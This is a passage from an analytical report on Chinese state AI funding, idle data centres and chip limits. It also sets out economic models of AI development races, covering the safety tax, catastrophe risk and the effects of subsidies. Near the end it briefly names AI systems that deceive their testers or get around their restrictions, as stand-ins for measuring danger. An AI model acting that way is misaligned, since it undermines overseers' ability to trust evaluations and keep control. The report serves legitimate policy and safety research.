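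Large-scale exports also provoke a reaction. China's solar panel exports rose from 155 gigawatts in 2022 to about 236 in 2024, and reached a record 68 gigawatts in March 2026 alone. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports a backlash from advanced economies, and says Beijing now sees domestic data centres as customers for its renewable energy. DiPippo and colleagues expect more tariffs and rival industrial policies if Chinese factories keep producing more than the country can buy. Wang suggests that other governments restrict access to their markets if they don't want what happened with electric cars to happen with AI.

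The argument works least well for data centres. A car factory with too few customers at home can export its cars, but a computing centre with slow connections and unpopular chips is unattractive to foreign customers too. Chinese technology companies are renting computing power abroad because they can't get enough good chips at home. Huxiu puts ByteDance's investment in the Malaysian state of Johor alone at more than $2.1 billion.

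### Do idle chips keep their value?

Even a badly timed investment can pay off if what it built lasts long enough. Sixth Tone compares China's empty data centres with the fibre-optic cables that American companies laid during the late-1990s internet boom. By some estimates, 85 to 95 per cent of the fibre was unused after the crash, but the cables were still there years later when Google, Facebook and Netflix needed cheap capacity.

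Chips become obsolete much faster than glass fibre. *警惕算力泡沫* puts the gap between chip generations at 12 months and warns that AI equipment may soon hold its value for less than two years. If each generation did twice as much work for the same money, a chip left unused for two years would have to compete with chips four times as cost-effective, and eventually its output wouldn't be worth the electricity needed to run it.

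Recent prices don't entirely support this gloomy view. According to 郭, the market now values some high-end chips at 70 per cent of their original price after five years. That probably reflects the shortage more than the quality of the chips. American export controls keep newer ones out of China, and Huawei can't make enough to replace them. An operator with old Nvidia chips has been lucky, but one with chips from an obscure domestic brand has no customers and little hope of finding any. If the controls were lifted or Chinese factories caught up, even old high-end chips would lose value quickly.

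A rack full of chips that nobody rents is a much worse investment than an empty rack, because chips are the main cost of a computing centre. At one computing park in western China, operators had filled less than 20 per cent of the racks in a new hall designed for 100,000 chips. If nobody has bought the chips for the other racks, most of the money is still unspent, and operators can use the hall and its power supply for better chips later.

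The American fibre boom also shows that private investors can overbuild without government help. They have done so repeatedly, as in Britain's railways in the 1840s. State and private overbuilding differ mostly in what happens afterwards. When private owners run out of money, their creditors usually sell what is left to somebody who can run it at the lower price. A local government can delay such a sale for years to protect jobs or avoid admitting a loss of public money.

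American data centres don't look overbuilt now. 郭 expects a vacancy rate of 1 per cent in North America and reports that customers have rented 95 per cent of the capacity under construction. The 1 per cent isn't comparable with the 63 per cent of chip time that goes unused in China, because a customer can rent a building and still leave its chips idle. Advance leases also don't prove that demand will last, because AI companies may be unable to pay their rent if they earn less than they expect. The United States has more to lose if that happens, with about 56 gigawatts of data centres against China's 24.

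### The campaign against involution

Chinese leaders have been trying to stop the price wars. Xi Jinping has called for an end to "disorderly" price competition, and the Politburo, the party's top decision-making body, has launched a formal campaign against involution. Companies have signed pledges to restrain themselves, officials have drafted a ban on selling below cost, and the state has arranged a few mergers. Wang judges that none of this has produced meaningful results so far. Many industry observers doubt that the state will push much harder, because low prices help spread AI through the economy.

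Beijing has taken more specific action on data centres. In early 2025 the NDRC began a national review, tightened its checks on projects planned after 20 March and banned local governments from taking part in small ones. According to a person familiar with the plans, it wanted new projects to have a signed customer and to meet a minimum level of use. Under those conditions, a city could no longer build first and look for tenants afterwards.

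The government is also trying to fill the centres that already exist. It has connected about 70 per cent of the country's AI computing capacity to a national network through which customers should be able to rent spare chips anywhere. But the network can't help customers if the spare chips don't suit their work, and software still runs poorly across different brands of chip. Economic Daily recommends that local governments subsidise the customers of computing centres rather than the builders, which would at least direct the money to centres that customers can use.

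It is too early to say how well this has worked. The figure of 36.8 per cent covers 2025, when many of the centres had already been built. But local enthusiasm for data centres has continued under the new rules. *Backlash vs boom* (Chen, 2026) reports that in July 2026 officials announced a 100-billion-yuan computing park on a barren island in Shatian, a small coastal town in Guangdong. Jiashan, a county next to Shanghai, has opened the first phase of a 5-billion-yuan data centre. Both are in the east, close to customers, so their capacity may well be used if they can get the right chips.

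The national plan for 2026 to 2030 makes a unified national market a core objective, partly to stop local governments from competing to subsidise the same industries. The 119 cities that chose AI did so in their own plans for the same five years.

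## What do models of technology races predict when a government subsidises?

Models of technology races predict that subsidising every developer makes AI more dangerous if safety is harder to scale up than performance. Subsidising a single developer can also reduce safety, unless the subsidy is so large that no other developer can keep up. These results are theoretical, and the models' numbers illustrate the incentives rather than estimate the risk from real companies.

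### A model of cheaper computing power

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager study subsidies most directly, in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*. In their model, several developers compete for a single prize. Each buys computing power at a given price, which a subsidy lowers, and divides that power between improving its system's performance and making the system safe.

A developer's performance, p, depends on how much compute it spends on performance, Xp:

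p = B·Xp^β

B is the developer's productivity, and β measures how strongly performance responds to compute. If β is 0.5, a developer needs four times the compute to double its performance. Jensen and colleagues chose this form because neural networks have improved roughly this way in experiments.

Safety, s, depends on the compute the developer spends on safety, Xs, and also on performance:

s = A·Xs^α·p^(−θ)

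A and α play the same roles for safety as B and β play for performance. The exponent θ measures the safety tax. If θ is 1, doubling a system's performance halves its safety unless the developer does more safety work. For self-driving cars θ might be low or even negative, because few people would buy a car that performed well but was unsafe.

The variable s is the odds against a developer causing a disaster. If s is 4, the odds are four to one, so the developer's chance of causing no disaster is s/(1+s), or 0.8. In the main version of the model, any developer can cause a disaster, whether or not it wins, so the chance of no disaster with two developers at s = 4 is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. In an alternative version, only the winner can cause one.

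A developer's chance of winning is its share of the total performance of all developers. If there is no disaster, the winner receives a prize worth 1 and the others receive nothing. If there is a disaster, nobody receives the prize and each developer loses an amount d. So in the main version each developer tries to maximise:

(chance of no disaster × chance of winning) − (chance of disaster × d) − cost of compute

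Safety work protects everyone, while work on performance helps a developer partly by reducing its rivals' chances of winning. Each developer therefore spends less on safety than the developers would choose together.

### When a subsidy for everyone backfires

Suppose a subsidy leads every developer to buy c times as much compute and divide it in the same proportions as before. The extra safety compute multiplies s by c^α. The extra performance compute multiplies p by c^β, which in turn multiplies s by c^(−θβ). Together, they multiply s by c^(α−θβ), so safety rises if θ is less than α/β and falls if θ is greater.

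The table shows two developers with α = β = 0.5 who both start at s = 4 and then quadruple their compute. The threshold for θ is 0.5/0.5 = 1.

| θ | s with an unchanged split | Chance of no disaster with an unchanged split | Chance of no disaster after developers adjust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.7 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 1.5 | 2.8 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

The last column accounts for developers changing how they split compute between safety and performance. The safer a system already is, the less its developer gains from more safety work. So when cheap compute makes systems safer, developers move some of it to performance, and when it makes systems more dangerous, they move some to safety. The figures come from solving the model's equations for the new split, assuming that developers lose only the prize in a disaster. The adjustment shrinks the subsidy's effect but doesn't reverse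 it.

Jensen and colleagues could not solve their model in general with algebra, so they wrote a program in which each developer repeatedly chooses its best response to the others' last choices, until none would change its choice. They tested each claim at many combinations of parameter values, so their results are well-tested regularities rather than proofs. For identical developers, the threshold of α/β held in both versions of the model.

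Nobody has measured θ for frontier AI. Jensen and colleagues cite Bai and co-authors (2022), who found that helpfulness and harmlessness improve at similar rates as language models grow. That is mildly encouraging, but a chatbot that refuses harmful requests could still be unsafe in other ways. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a company which delays a release for more testing may lose customers to less cautious rivals. In the model, this would be true even if θ were zero, because compute used for testing can't improve performance, so the warning isn't evidence of which side of the threshold the industry is on.

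Customers may push developers towards safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) assumes that businesses building products on an AI system bear some of the costs when it is unsafe, so its developer can charge more for a safer one. In this model, subsidies raise both safety investment and profits, at the taxpayer's expense. But the model leaves out catastrophic risks, and businesses have much less reason to pay for protection against a disaster that would mostly harm other people.

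### Backing a single developer

A government can also lower the price of compute for only one developer. Unless θ is low, this reduces safety at first, because the recipient buys more compute and its performance rises faster than its safety. But as the recipient's price for compute falls towards zero, the chance of a disaster also approaches zero. The other developers can no longer compete, so the recipient can stop worrying about performance and spend its cheap compute on safety.

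This conclusion depends on the prize being fixed. A real company with no serious rivals might still want a more capable system because it could sell the system for more, or because its managers wanted the technology sooner. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that the result would then not be strictly true. The subsidy would also have to be far larger than the National AI fund's investment in DeepSeek.

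For more modest subsidies, the best recipient depends on the safety tax. Jensen and colleagues model two developers, one twice as productive as the other, and halve the price of compute for one or both. When the safety tax is very high, subsidising nobody is safest. When it is fairly high, subsidising only the more productive developer is safest, because a bigger lead lets that developer spend more on safety. When the tax is low, subsidising the weaker developer is better than subsidising the stronger one. Both would then willingly invest in safety, but a wider gap would lead the weaker one to skimp on it.

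That last result changes if only the winner can cause a disaster. The weaker developer's corner-cutting then matters less, and helping the more productive developer is better whenever θ is above −1.

Favouring careful developers can also backfire. Suppose one developer correctly judges how hard safety is and its rival underestimates it. If only the winner can cause a disaster, subsidising the careful developer is reliably better only when the rival is far more complacent. When their views are closer, subsidising the complacent one may be safer. If both can cause a disaster, even a very large gap between their views doesn't guarantee that subsidising the careful developer is better.

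The same thing happens when developers differ in how much they would lose from a disaster. In one example, where one developer stood to lose twice as much as the other, halving the price of compute was safer at every value of θ when the subsidy went to the less worried developer. Subsidising the worried developer puts pressure on its rival, which responds by neglecting safety. Subsidising the less worried developer relieves that pressure, and the worried one doesn't sacrifice much safety to catch up. But when Jensen and colleagues made safety work ten times as productive and performance work half as productive, subsidising the worried developer became safer at high values of θ.

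### A desperate follower

Subsidies also change the gap between the leader and the followers. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states whose knowledge of a dangerous technology grows over time. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The powerful version is more likely to win but more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states.

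If the two states are only moderately hostile, or the follower's technology is too weak to win, the follower waits. Helping it catch up then makes the race more dangerous, because it gains technology worth deploying. But if hostility is high and the follower has a reasonable chance of winning, it will risk deploying technology it doesn't yet understand. Helping it catch up then reduces the danger, because it can get the same performance more safely.

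This seems to contradict Jensen and colleagues, who find that a narrower gap makes a race more dangerous when the safety tax is high. The results differ largely because the follower catches up in different ways. In Jensen and colleagues' model, it uses more compute, and higher performance makes safety harder. In Stafford and colleagues' model, it learns, and knowledge makes any given level of performance safer. A fund might therefore calm a desperate follower by paying for research, but might not if it only buys the follower more chips.

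A subsidy could also prevent a deal between the leader and the follower. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) studies pacts in which the follower gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards of being first are high, such a pact works only if the gap between them is neither too wide nor too narrow. If the follower's government narrows the gap with public money, the leader has less reason to offer a deal, because it could lose its lead by sharing its knowledge.

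### Adding competitors

Jensen and colleagues hold the number of developers fixed, but state funds often help create new ones. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) offers a simple model of how extra competitors affect a race.

In their model, n teams each have a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and choose a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of capability minus safety builds AI first, and then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. When μ is high, capability matters more to winning than skimping on safety does. The teams' enmity, e, ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind losing to a rival, to 1, where it finds losing as bad as a disaster.

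Suppose that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If one of n teams lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But lower safety also makes disaster more likely if the team wins. Its chance of winning is about 1/n, so its expected loss is ε/n. The team stops lowering its safety when the gain equals the loss, at s = μ/(en), or stays at full safety if that figure is above 1. With more teams, each is less likely to win, so its expected loss from lowering safety is smaller.

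Armstrong and colleagues also derive formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 2 and e = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

However, more teams can make the race safer if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. Only weak teams cut corners in that situation, and the best of many teams is unlikely to be weak. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 per cent to 1.3 per cent.

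Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, reaches a similar conclusion about speed. Each lab in this model chooses what share of its compute to spend on making AI more capable. With three labs, each takes account of only a third of the danger that its own speed creates, but it keeps all the benefit of arriving sooner. A lab will accept another month of delay only if the delay reduces the accumulated danger by at least

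N·r + κ(N−1)π

where N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how much a head start improves a lab's odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. In Gan's example the required reduction is 5.0 per cent for two labs, 8.3 per cent for three and 10.6 per cent for four. Labs therefore spend 11 per cent of their compute on capability research when there are two of them, 50 per cent when there are three and 95 per cent when there are four. The chance of catastrophe rises from 53 to 75 to 81 per cent.

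The levels mean little, because Gan took the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and fitted κ so that three labs would spend half their compute on research. The direction is more informative, but it depends partly on how much danger each new lab adds. If every lab adds its own fixed amount of danger, labs may slow down as their number grows. In the cases Gan calculated, though, total risk still rose with each added lab, up to five.

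In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do most intellectual work at least as well as people. In their model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also makes AGI safer when there are few firms, but more dangerous beyond a critical number of firms. At that number, firms no longer expect to gain from AGI on balance. They keep racing, Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), because a rival's catastrophe would hurt them even if they had dropped out.

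Dziuda concludes that governments might limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain. A guidance fund that starts a new AI company in every province would do the opposite. But a firm with no chance of winning puts little pressure on the leaders, so the effect of state money depends mainly on whether it adds a serious contender.

Competition can also produce too few entrants. In *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), firms may rush to release products first, or they may wait to learn from the dangers their rivals discover. An entry subsidy could help when every firm is waiting. The model predicts more rushing when firms use similar technology, as many did in China's hundred-model war.

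### Paying for safety instead of speed

A government could tie its funding to safety work. Han and co-authors (2021), whose research Jensen and colleagues summarise, compare taxes on unsafe development with rewards for safe development. Both can reduce risk under some conditions, but only taxes can lead to overregulation that holds back useful innovation. This favours rewards when officials aren't sure how dangerous a technology is. Han and co-authors leave out competition between countries, though, and a government that fears falling behind has a reason to tax too little.

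Both policies assume that officials can tell safe work from unsafe work. Compute is a poor way to distinguish them because a developer can use the same chips for either. A company that receives free compute for safety research may move its own compute to improving performance.

Even when safety money reaches its target, labs may respond by racing faster, which cancels some of the benefit. In Gan's example, three labs each start by devoting 5 per cent of their compute to safety. If a rule raises this to 25 per cent, the labs speed up, and the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75 to 54 per cent. If safety research instead becomes 25 per cent more productive, the risk would fall to 63 per cent if the labs kept their old speed, but they race faster and it falls only to 66 per cent. Across the higher productivity levels Gan considers, faster racing cancels between a quarter and a third of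 the benefit.

Stafford and colleagues find that safer technology can increase the total risk. Suppose two states could each deploy a powerful weapon with a 20 per cent chance of disaster. Both consider this too dangerous, so they use a weaker version with a 1 per cent chance instead. Safety research then halves the powerful weapon's risk to 10 per cent, and both decide to deploy it. The risk from each state's weapon has now risen from 1 to 10 per cent. The danger of such an increase is smaller when hostility is high, because hostile states may deploy the powerful version anyway. Further safety improvements would eventually reduce the total risk.

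Safety research looks more promising in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), which models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Disaster becomes possible only when the more advanced firm gets ahead of a steadily rising safety threshold. Both firms race if the danger is low, but they can hold each other to a safe pace without government intervention if it is high. In between, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects of the other. Faster progress in safety makes restraint possible in more situations, but doesn't always rule out racing.

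The results differ partly because the labs in Gan's model choose one speed for the whole race, so they can't slow down in return when a rival does. Real companies do change their plans in response to each other, so public money for safety research looks better than it does in Gan's model, at least when companies can see what their rivals are doing.

### What rivals know and expect

The developers in Jensen and colleagues' model know each other's abilities exactly. Armstrong and colleagues find that such knowledge is usually harmful, because a leader that sees a rival close behind will cut corners. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) examines the effect of such knowledge on states developing a military technology. According to Jensen and colleagues, the paper finds that making capabilities public reduces risk, except when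 the race is so fierce that cutting corners almost guarantees victory.

A state that overestimates its rival may spend too much on performance, according to the 2024 version of the same paper. Announcements of large state funds could easily lead states to overestimate their rivals, since such funds often invest far less than their targets.

Secrecy also makes restraint harder to maintain. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that can hide its progress until it releases a product may build a large lead before its rival reacts, which makes breaking an informal truce more attractive. Government money could make restraint easier if it came with a duty to report on unreleased systems, or harder if it came with military secrecy.

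In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), the same economists examine trust. Each firm would like to stop if its rival stopped too, but suspects that its rival may never stop. If this suspicion is strong enough, both firms continue until there is a disaster. State backing could strengthen the suspicion. A private company has to stop when investors lose patience, but rivals may expect a national champion to continue whatever happens. If a government backed an AI developer as firmly as Japan has backed Rapidus, the developer's competitors would probably be less willing to slow down.

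Fear of disaster may not be enough to stop the race either. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a race for AGI in which the winner gets almost all the benefits and everyone shares the harm. A worse catastrophe doesn't deter the competitors, and it widens the range of conditions in which they deploy at an expected loss. The paper proposes making developers liable for harm or sharing the prize. A state fund with large stakes in several rivals would share the prize in a sense, because it would gain whichever of them won. The National AI fund's stakes in DeepSeek and Moonshot are far too small to have this effect.

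### Where the subsidy model departs from real programmes

Jensen and colleagues include compute as the only input because it is central to AI progress and companies can buy hardware faster than they can hire researchers. But if safety depends heavily on scarce experts, more compute will do little to improve it, so α would be low. With β at 0.5, lowering α from 0.5 to 0.25 would cut the threshold for θ from 1 to 0.5, making compute subsidies more likely to reduce safety. A shortage of good training data would have the opposite effect, because extra compute would improve performance less.

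The model also assumes that developers can buy as much compute as they want at the going price. Chinese developers can't do this while export controls and SMIC's limited capacity restrict the supply of good chips. If every developer receives a subsidy and the number of chips stays the same, they will mostly bid up the price, so the factor c stays close to 1 and safety hardly changes. If only one developer receives a subsidy, it gets chips that would have gone to the others, which changes the gap between them more than the total amount of AI development.

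The model's most important assumption is that the government wants safety. In the model, a very large subsidy makes AI safer because one developer can win easily. A government that mainly wants to win may insist that its champion keep improving performance even after it has a comfortable lead. Rival governments are also unlikely to let their own companies fall hopelessly behind. If two governments each halve the price of compute for otherwise identical champions, neither champion gains a lead, and safety falls if θ is above α/β.

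Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a public project that puts safety first can sometimes improve the outcome, and that private competitors may become more careful in response. Gan's example suggests that this response could be small. When one of three labs slows almost to a halt, the other two reduce their research share only from 50 to 35 per cent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent, compared with 6 per cent if all three follow the same rule. A government project that joined the existing labs instead of replacing one of them would presumably achieve less.

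### What researchers would have to measure

To apply these models to a real fund, researchers would need several quantities that the usual studies of state investment don't collect.

| Quantity | When a subsidy is more likely to reduce safety | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| How safety scales compared with performance (α, β and θ) | θ is greater than α/β | Safety tests on models built with different amounts of compute and safety work |
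| Extra compute | The safety tax is high and the money buys chips that developers would not otherwise have had | Orders and computing budgets before and after funding |
| The recipient's lead | The money brings a follower level with the leader when the safety tax is high | Time between the releases of comparable models |
| The number of serious competitors | The money adds a developer that could plausibly win | Companies able to train frontier models with and without state support |
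| The value of a small lead | Being slightly ahead brings most of the prize | Sales, or military advantages, that go to whoever is first |
| Visibility | Rivals can't tell whether the recipient has slowed down | Delay between finishing a system internally and disclosing it |
| Use of the extra money | The recipient puts most of it into performance | Share of compute that goes to safety before and after funding |

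Accountants could measure some of these quantities if companies disclosed their accounts. The safety tax is much harder to measure because θ concerns the odds of a disaster that has not happened. Researchers would have to use substitutes, such as how often a system deceives its testers or gets around its restrictions, and then show that these predict the danger. Until they can do this, nobody will know whether cheaper compute for everyone makes AI safer or more dangerous, even if they know how much a government has spent.

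## Do state funds speed up AI development?

State-directed funds have probably done little to advance the world's best AI models. They may have helped Chinese developers catch up, mostly by paying for chips and data centres. They are more likely to speed up the spread of AI through the economy.

Speeding up AI can mean advancing the frontier, helping followers catch up or spreading its use. The frontier advances when a developer builds a model more capable than any before. A follower catches up when it matches that model some months later. AI spreads when factories, hospitals and offices start using it, often with models well behind the best. A city that pays clinics to use an existing model speeds up the spread without making any model better. The frontier's pace largely determines how long safety researchers have to prepare, while catching up narrows the leader's margin. Spread affects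 the race less directly, by bringing in revenue that can pay for the next model.

### One fund and one year's spending

The National AI fund has 60.06 billion yuan and a life of 13 years, so it can invest an average of 4.6 billion yuan a year. At 6.7 yuan to the dollar, that is about $690 million.

Technology companies spend far more on buildings and equipment. Alibaba and Tencent together spent 131.9 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2026, according to 金融界's *一个季度烧掉1319亿！腾讯、阿里All in AI，资本开支双双激增* (2026). ByteDance, which owns TikTok, is not listed and publishes no comparable figure, but it was considering spending up to $70 billion for the year, according to 丁's *银行“抢着借钱”，字节贷款近2000亿搞AI？* (2026). Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) adds up the four largest American spenders' own guidance.

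| Who is spending | Billion yuan a year | Billion dollars a year |
|---|---|---|
| National AI fund, averaged over 13 years | 4.6 | 0.7 |
| Alibaba and Tencent, third quarter of 2026 times four | 528 | 79 |
| ByteDance, highest figure under discussion for 2026 | 469 | 70 |
| Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, guidance for 2026 | 4,820–4,960 | 720–740 |

The fund invests an average of about 0.5 per cent of what the three Chinese companies spend each year and 0.1 per cent of what the four American ones do. Alibaba alone spends the fund's yearly average in just over eight days. In the second quarter it spent 67.8 billion yuan, more than the fund will invest in its lifetime, according to 饶 (2026), in *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*.

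The Chinese totals may be too high. Tencent described its payments in the second and third quarters as abnormally large, and ByteDance may spend less than $70 billion. A Goldman Sachs note, *AI大战*, forecast only $100 billion for these three companies and Baidu together, which would raise the fund's share to 0.7 per cent. The fund will also probably invest more in its early years. But even if it spent everything in one year, that would be about 6 per cent of the three companies' spending.

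The fund matters more to a developer without a shopping or advertising business to pay for its chips. 战投观察 reports that the fund led a Moonshot funding round that raised more than $3.5 billion. Moonshot might have filled the round without the fund, but unlike Alibaba, it could not have paid such a sum from the profits of another business.

Public funding is smaller still at the frontier. American companies pay for most frontier development themselves, and the four in the table are spending nearly three times as much as two years ago, according to *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026). The $874 million that Washington offered seven chip companies in July is about 0.1 per cent of the four companies' total spending this year. Gulf sovereign wealth funds have also bought shares in American developers, but private investors wanted the same shares.

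### Vouchers, cheap power and state telecoms

State support also includes compute vouchers, which several Chinese cities give companies to cover part of the bill for rented computing power. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) reports that Beijing has committed 100 million yuan (about $15 million) a year to such subsidies for companies working with large models, and that Shenzhen, Shanghai and Chengdu have similar schemes. The paper puts the cost of training a model on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's best in 2023, at more than $100 million. The vouchers therefore can't do much for frontier development, though they are large enough to help a law firm or a hospital supplier adapt an existing model.

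Cheap electricity could be worth more than the National AI fund's investments. If all of China's data centres, about 24 gigawatts, ran at full power all year and local governments cut the price by 0.2 yuan per kilowatt-hour, the centres would save 42 billion yuan a year, nine times the fund's average annual investment. Even on these generous assumptions, the saving is only 4 per cent of what Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are spending. Cheap land is worth even less, because chips are the main cost of a computing centre. A loan of 100 billion yuan at one percentage point below the market rate would save the borrower a billion yuan a year.

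China's state telecoms companies and large technology companies were expected to invest 490 billion yuan in AI in 2025, up from about 310 billion the year before, according to China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance*. Fintech News Hong Kong reports that Bank of America expected total Chinese capital spending on AI of 600 to 700 billion yuan that year, with as much as 400 billion from government. The 490 billion and the 400 billion probably overlap, because the first includes spending by China Mobile, a state telecoms company, which Bank of America could easily have counted as government spending.

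Goldman Sachs also considers much of China's AI investment state-led. It cites plans to put 2 trillion yuan into computing networks between 2026 and 2030, or 400 billion a year. If that money comes on top of what the three companies spend, the state will provide well over a quarter of the combined total. The 400 billion is almost 90 times as large as an estimate of public support based on the National AI fund alone. It is also much less certain, because the 2 trillion is only planned and the telecoms companies would have made some of their investment anyway as ordinary business.

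The broad support is clearest in buildings and power. Goldman Sachs puts China's installed data centre capacity in mid-2025 at 60 per cent of America's, and attributes the low spending behind it partly to cheap construction. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* puts China's AI build-out, measured by investment, at only 15 to 20 per cent of the American level. Both estimates can be right, because capacity includes ordinary web hosting and a data centre full of weak chips draws as much electricity as one full of strong chips.

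Matty Zhao, a Bank of America analyst, told the South China Morning Post that the chip bottleneck depends on technology, and that the government would start with what it is good at (quoted in Tech Wire Asia). This probably helps explain why so much public money has done so little to speed up frontier AI development. Officials can provide land and power quickly, but developers are mainly waiting for chips.

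### Is the limit chips or money?

The strongest evidence that chips limit AI development comes from companies that have money but can't freely spend it on computing power. Chinese developers had been getting around American export controls by renting Nvidia chips in other countries. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The Business Times reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it entirely loses access to chips abroad.

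On the day the rule took effect, Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, told investors that global changes in computing policy might lead the company to lower its long-term computing targets and overall investment plan. 饶 reports that Wu also expects cloud revenue to grow by 30 to 45 per cent next year, compared with 53 per cent in the latest quarter. If a shortage of money had been limiting Alibaba's investment, losing access to some chips would not have lowered the amount it planned to invest. A state fund that bought Alibaba shares in November would have been adding money when the company had fewer chips to buy.

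Wang agrees that funding is not the binding constraint, and so expects American limits on investment in Chinese AI to change little. But *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) quotes DeepSeek's founder as saying, "We simply can't afford to train the largest models." Logan Wright, who co-wrote the Rhodium study, thinks financing will probably be more decisive than chips in the long run.

Wright's case rests on how little Chinese AI models earn. Rhodium Group expects 13 listed Chinese companies to double their spending on AI infrastructure this year, to 932 billion yuan. Revenue from their AI labs covers less than 8 per cent of that, according to *China's tech giants double AI spending to $139bn* (2026). China's AI models together bring in about $10.7 billion a year, roughly a tenth of the combined revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic report.

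The companies have been raising money to match. ByteDance set out to borrow $20 billion and borrowed $29.6 billion. It also sold its games studio Moonton for $6 billion. 凤凰网's *因加大AI投入，字节跳动2026上半年净利润下降* (2026) reports that ByteDance's net profit margin fell from 26 per cent in 2023 to about 16.7 per cent in the first half of 2026, and that the model developer Zhipu has started a $5 billion sale of shares and convertible bonds. Alibaba sold HK$80 billion of new shares in August.

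I would not read all of this as a shortage.

ByteDance's lenders offered more than $30 billion, and 丁 reports that the interest rate is among the lowest any Chinese technology company has paid for this kind of loan. Citigroup and JPMorgan coordinated the loan, so ByteDance didn't need a state fund. Negative cash flow also occurs in the United States, where four of the five biggest spenders invested more in the third quarter than their operations brought in, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

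State funding lets a developer buy more chips only if the developer can't already afford all the chips suppliers will sell it. Suppose a developer has 10 billion yuan and chips cost 100,000 yuan each. If suppliers will sell it only 60,000 chips, it spends 6 billion yuan and has 4 billion left, so another 3 billion from a state fund would not buy any more chips. If suppliers will sell it 150,000, it can afford only 100,000 on its own, and the state's 3 billion would buy 30,000 more.

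A shortage also raises prices. If the same chips cost 200,000 yuan each, the developer could afford only 50,000 of them and would run out of money before suppliers ran out of chips. The same shortage may therefore leave DeepSeek short of money and Alibaba short of chips to buy. State equity would then speed up independent developers more than large technology companies, partly by letting them outbid other buyers, which doesn't increase the total number of chips.

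Public money could do more by increasing the supply of chips. Alibaba's executives say that their new V900 chip, three times as powerful as its predecessor, will go into mass production in early 2027, and that Alibaba will then be able to train very large models on its own chips. Tencent expects all Chinese developers to depend on domestic chips in the long run. 中财网's *阿里、腾讯释放同一个信号* (2026) reports both claims, along with the companies' forecasts that their capital spending will fall after 2028. The executives had a reason to reassure investors, because new export controls came in the same week. Somala and Bye are much less optimistic, and estimate that Huawei will stay four years behind Nvidia until 2030. If the executives are right, extra money would start to buy Chinese developers more computing power around 2027.

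### How far behind are Chinese models?

Chinese models nearly caught up with American ones on some popular tests in 2024 and early 2025. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* compared each country's best models on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The American lead shrank from 9.26 per cent in January 2024 to 1.70 per cent in February 2025.

Models that are close in votes can still be months apart. In January 2026, Epoch AI used an index that combines many benchmarks to estimate that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Both measures cover only released models, so they exclude any that developers are using only in-house.

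State funds explain little of the early narrowing. The National AI fund was about a month old when Stanford's comparison ended, and DeepSeek took no outside money until the round that the fund later joined. The China Internet Investment Fund started much earlier, but of its 36 or more AI investments, 13 were in AI chip companies and only six were in model developers, none of them DeepSeek, Moonshot or Alibaba.

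A rough calculation shows how much time public money could save Chinese AI developers. If their usable computing power doubles every year, in line with the growth in spending that Rhodium Group expects for 2026, support that raises it by a fraction *x* puts them log₂(1 + *x*) years ahead of where they would otherwise be. The National AI fund's yearly average adds about 0.5 per cent to the three big companies' spending, a gain of two and a half days. The broader 400 billion yuan a year would add 40 per cent, a gain of almost six months.

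Six months would be nearly as long as the average lag Epoch AI found. But the calculation assumes that every yuan of state money buys chips as good as Alibaba's and that leading developers use them. Much of the money has gone to buildings, power connections and chips that now stand idle, and some has replaced money that companies would have spent themselves. The real gain is therefore probably well under six months, though nobody has measured it. The calculation also leaves out better algorithms, which a follower can partly copy from published research without a subsidy.

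### Cheaper models and wider use

State support more plausibly affects how quickly AI spreads, because subsidies for users work even with old models and mediocre chips. Answering users' requests, called inference, needs less powerful hardware than training, so export controls hinder it less. Tencent, for example, says it can run its efficient models on a small number of domestic chips.

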